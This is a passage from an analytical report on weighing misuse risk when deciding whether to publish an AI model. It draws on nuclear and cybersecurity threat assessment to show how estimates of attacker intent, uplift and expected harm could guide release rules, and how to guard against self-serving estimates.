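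The nuclear industry objected that some weapons on the draft list would be too expensive to defend against, or that defending against them was the government's job. The analysts then dropped certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence and what defenses were reasonable, but the GAO thought the process made the industry appear to have influenced the threat assessment. The commissioners then left out two weapons the analysts believed terrorists could plausibly use. They gave no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop.

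A government may be right to decide that a defense costs too much. But if it puts that decision into the threat estimate, readers cannot tell whether the estimate leaves out a weapon because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because defending against it would be expensive.

Other countries can underestimate attackers too. Bunn, Roth and Tobey report in *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats* that nuclear security experts in several countries dismiss tactics that criminals have already used elsewhere. In 2009 a gang with automatic weapons landed a helicopter on the roof of a Swedish cash depot, blew open the vault and flew away. Few planners would have considered Sweden a high-threat country, but much of the gang had come from Serbia.

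Bunn and colleagues also point out that past attackers may have brought only as many people as they thought they needed, which weakens the case for using earlier attacks to decide how many attackers to plan for. They want every country to protect its most dangerous nuclear material against at least a modest group of well-armed outsiders working with an insider. Under this proposal, evidence about local attackers could justify more protection, but never less than that minimum.

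### Scores and levels in computer security

US federal agencies can assess risks to their computer systems with the 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor separately considers an attacker's capability, intent and targeting, which is how specifically the attacker has singled out the organization. The assessor uses these to estimate how likely someone is to start an attack, then estimates how likely the attack is to do harm, and combines the two estimates. NIST does not prescribe a formula for this.

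A developer could borrow the separate estimate of whether anyone will try, but NIST's ratings are too coarse for this. According to Rolling Thunder Security's summary, NIST's likelihood scale assigns 10 to "very high", 8 to "high" and 5 to "moderate". A score of 10 does not mean an attack is twice as likely as one that scores 5, and estimates of attempt rates can differ by a factor of thousands. Targeting is also hard to apply, because a developer does not know who the victims of a published model would be.

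Engineers who protect factories and power stations use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. They divide a plant into zones, assess the risk to each one, and give it a target security level, according to the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes a scale from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the zone should withstand | Attacker's resources | Skills | Motivation |
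|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specific requirement | – | – | – |
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

Level 1 requires no bad intent. An example from PLCnext, a platform for industrial automation, is an operator who disregards the rules for handling equipment.

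From level 2 upward, resources and motivation rise together, and skill never falls. The scale therefore has no obvious place for an untrained fanatic or a skilled team with little interest in attacking. A developer has to consider both, because a model might help the fanatic a great deal, while most of the skilled people who download it will never attack anyone. The levels also describe how determined an attacker is, but not how many such attackers there are.

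### When attackers adapt

Some agencies have reduced these judgments to one number by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). The US Department of Homeland Security used this formula for terrorism. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, objected that the three terms are not independent. Terrorists may choose a target because it is poorly defended or because destroying it would do great damage.

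Suppose two sites each face a 10% chance of attack, an attack on either has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 50 at each site, or 100 in total. If the government improves the defenses at one site so that only 10% of attacks there succeed, the formula gives a new total of 60. But if the attackers all switch to the other site, its chance of attack rises to 20% and the total is still 100.

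NIST calls this response threat shifting. Attackers may also wait, add resources or change their methods, and NIST warns that their responses are not always predictable.

Attackers may also adapt to a release decision. If a published model makes one attack easier, some of the people who attempt it would otherwise have attempted a different one. In their case, the release adds only the difference in harm between the two attacks. A developer can still estimate the added harm by multiplying, but it should subtract the harm from the attacks that people would give up.

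### Models that count attackers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimated how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage each success does. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly damage. The first two estimates depend on intent because they cover only people who do attack, not everyone who could.

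The researchers first estimated all four numbers for attackers with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how the numbers would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. Finally, they used a computer to draw values repeatedly from the range of estimates for each number and calculate a range for the total damage.

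If a model raised each of the four numbers by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double. The researchers found that the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, and that no single factor was mainly responsible. A developer that tested only how often attacks succeed would therefore miss part of the increase.

The inputs are still weak. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one kind of attack, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates in large numbers. The simulated estimates of probabilities mostly matched the human ones, but those for increases in the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were often lower. The simulated estimates also had less uncertainty, which doesn't show that they were more accurate.

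The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but it also means that the numbers most affected by intent are among the least certain. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. The 2026 cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues cannot confirm those figures, because the team fitted its baseline to an outside total.

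### How much intent would change the decision?

A developer that cannot estimate the attempt rate well can still work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. This applies the threshold test from defense planning to a large group of people.

In this invented example, 10 million novices could use a published model to attempt an attack. The model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, each success does $10 billion of harm, and the release brings $500 million of benefits a year. The break-even intent rate is the share of novices who would have to attempt an attack each year for the expected harm to equal the benefit:

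break-even rate = yearly benefit / (people × uplift × harm per success)

= $500 million / (10 million × 0.0009 × $10 billion)

≈ 5.6 per million

At that rate, novices would make about 56 attempts a year. The model would add one success every 20 years, or an average of $500 million of harm a year.

The developer should publish the model if every credible estimate of the attempt rate is between 0.1 and 2 per million, and withhold it if every credible estimate is between 10 and 50. In either case, the developer does not need to estimate intent more precisely. If the estimates range from 2 to 20, the decision depends on intent.

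Better evidence is then valuable, as it was for the defense planner. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2 or 20 per million, the expected harm is $990 million a year and the developer should withhold. A study that revealed the rate would be worth up to $160 million a year, because there is a 50% chance it would let the developer publish and gain $320 million.

The break-even rate depends on the other estimates:

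| Change to the example | Break-even rate per million |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Uplift is 0.03 points | 17 |
| Uplift is 0.27 points | 1.9 |
| More skilled attackers also add $200 million of harm a year | 3.3 |
| Publication doubles the attempt rate | 2.6 before publication |
| Each success does $1 trillion of harm | 0.056 |

The fifth row matters because the only attempt rate a developer can observe is the one before release. If that rate is 3 per million, the developer would publish under the simple test. But if publication doubles the rate and the chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the added harm is $570 million a year, more than the benefit.

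The last row is closer to a severe epidemic. Righetti's estimate for graduates with AI help was 0.06 attempts per million people a year. That figure is for a different group, but it shows that even a very low attempt rate may not justify publishing a model that helps people cause a pandemic.

### Three rules for release

A developer could use these estimates in at least three ways. It could look at capability alone and publish any model whose uplift is below a fixed limit. It could use that limit as a first screen, and publish a model that exceeds it only if even the highest credible attempt rate is below the break-even rate. Or it could calculate the full expected harm and publish if the benefit exceeds it.

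The next table applies these rules to four invented models, with a limit of 0.05 percentage points. The number of novices, the harm per success and the yearly benefit are the same as before.

| Uplift in points | Credible attempts per million | Added harm per year | Capability alone | Screen, then intent | Full expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1–3 | $10–30 million | Publish | Publish | Publish |
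| 0.09 | 0.5–2 | $45–180 million | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| 0.09 | 2–20 | $180 million–1.8 billion | Withhold | Withhold | Depends on the estimate |
| 0.04 | 20–60 | $800 million–2.4 billion | Publish | Publish | Withhold |

The best argument for judging capability alone is that a developer can set the limit in advance and others can repeat the tests. Nobody can then get a dangerous model approved by arguing that few people would misuse it. Judging capability alone also leads to the right decision when a model adds almost no uplift, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss, or when the possible harm is so large that any plausible attempt rate is too high.

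But the rule withholds the second model, which would do more good than harm. It also publishes the fourth, whose small uplift would reach many people willing to use it, so ignoring intent is not always the cautious choice. Even the limit implies an attempt rate, because with these figures 0.05 points balances harm and benefit only if 10 novices per million attempt an attack each year.

Using capability as a first screen resembles the IAEA's method. The developer does not have to study motives if a model helps nobody attack, and it keeps a model that exceeds the limit private unless there is good evidence that few people would misuse it. This protects against an optimistic guess about misuse, but the developer may withhold the third model even if the true attempt rate is only 2 per million.

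The fourth model still passes the screen because the developer considers intent only after a model exceeds the limit. To fix this, the developer could screen models by the harm they would add at the highest credible attempt rate, rather than by uplift. This would require at least a rough upper estimate of intent for every model.

Calculating full expected harm accounts for everything in the example. It also lets a developer compare safeguards, because an expected-harm model can show, at least roughly, how much each one reduces risk. The SaferAI researchers point out that a capability threshold cannot show this.

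Its weakness is clearest for the third model. The developer publishes if it estimates 4 attempts per million, which puts the expected harm at $360 million, but withholds if it estimates 8, which puts the harm at $720 million. Existing evidence could hardly distinguish between those rates, so a developer that wants to publish can choose 4 without saying anything obviously false.

### Guarding against convenient estimates

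The NRC's experience suggests this worry is realistic even when a regulator, rather than the company that bears the cost, makes the estimate. The agency later changed its process. According to an update to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, another branch now receives the industry's comments first, and the threat analysts seek those comments only after giving senior managers an initial assessment.

An AI developer could similarly have outsiders estimate attempt rates before anyone knows how the model performed. Zhang compares specifying attackers before an evaluation to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. A developer that fixed its range of attempt rates in advance could not lower the range after a worrying test result. It would also need a rule for revising the range in response to real evidence, such as a sharp rise in misuse of its closed models.

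Leaving intent out of the decision would not remove the temptation to skew it toward release. A developer can also choose a weak test, compare the model with a more dangerous baseline, or overstate the benefits. The benefits may be the easiest to exaggerate because no laboratory trial can measure them.

Outsiders can check these choices only if they can see them. Most of the NRC's threat analysis is not public, according to its *Threat Assessment*. Publishing details of the weapons a plant can stop could help attackers plan, but publishing a range of attempt rates for a large group of people would help them much less. If a developer published that range along with the break-even rate, readers who disagreed about intent could see whether their own estimates would change the decision.
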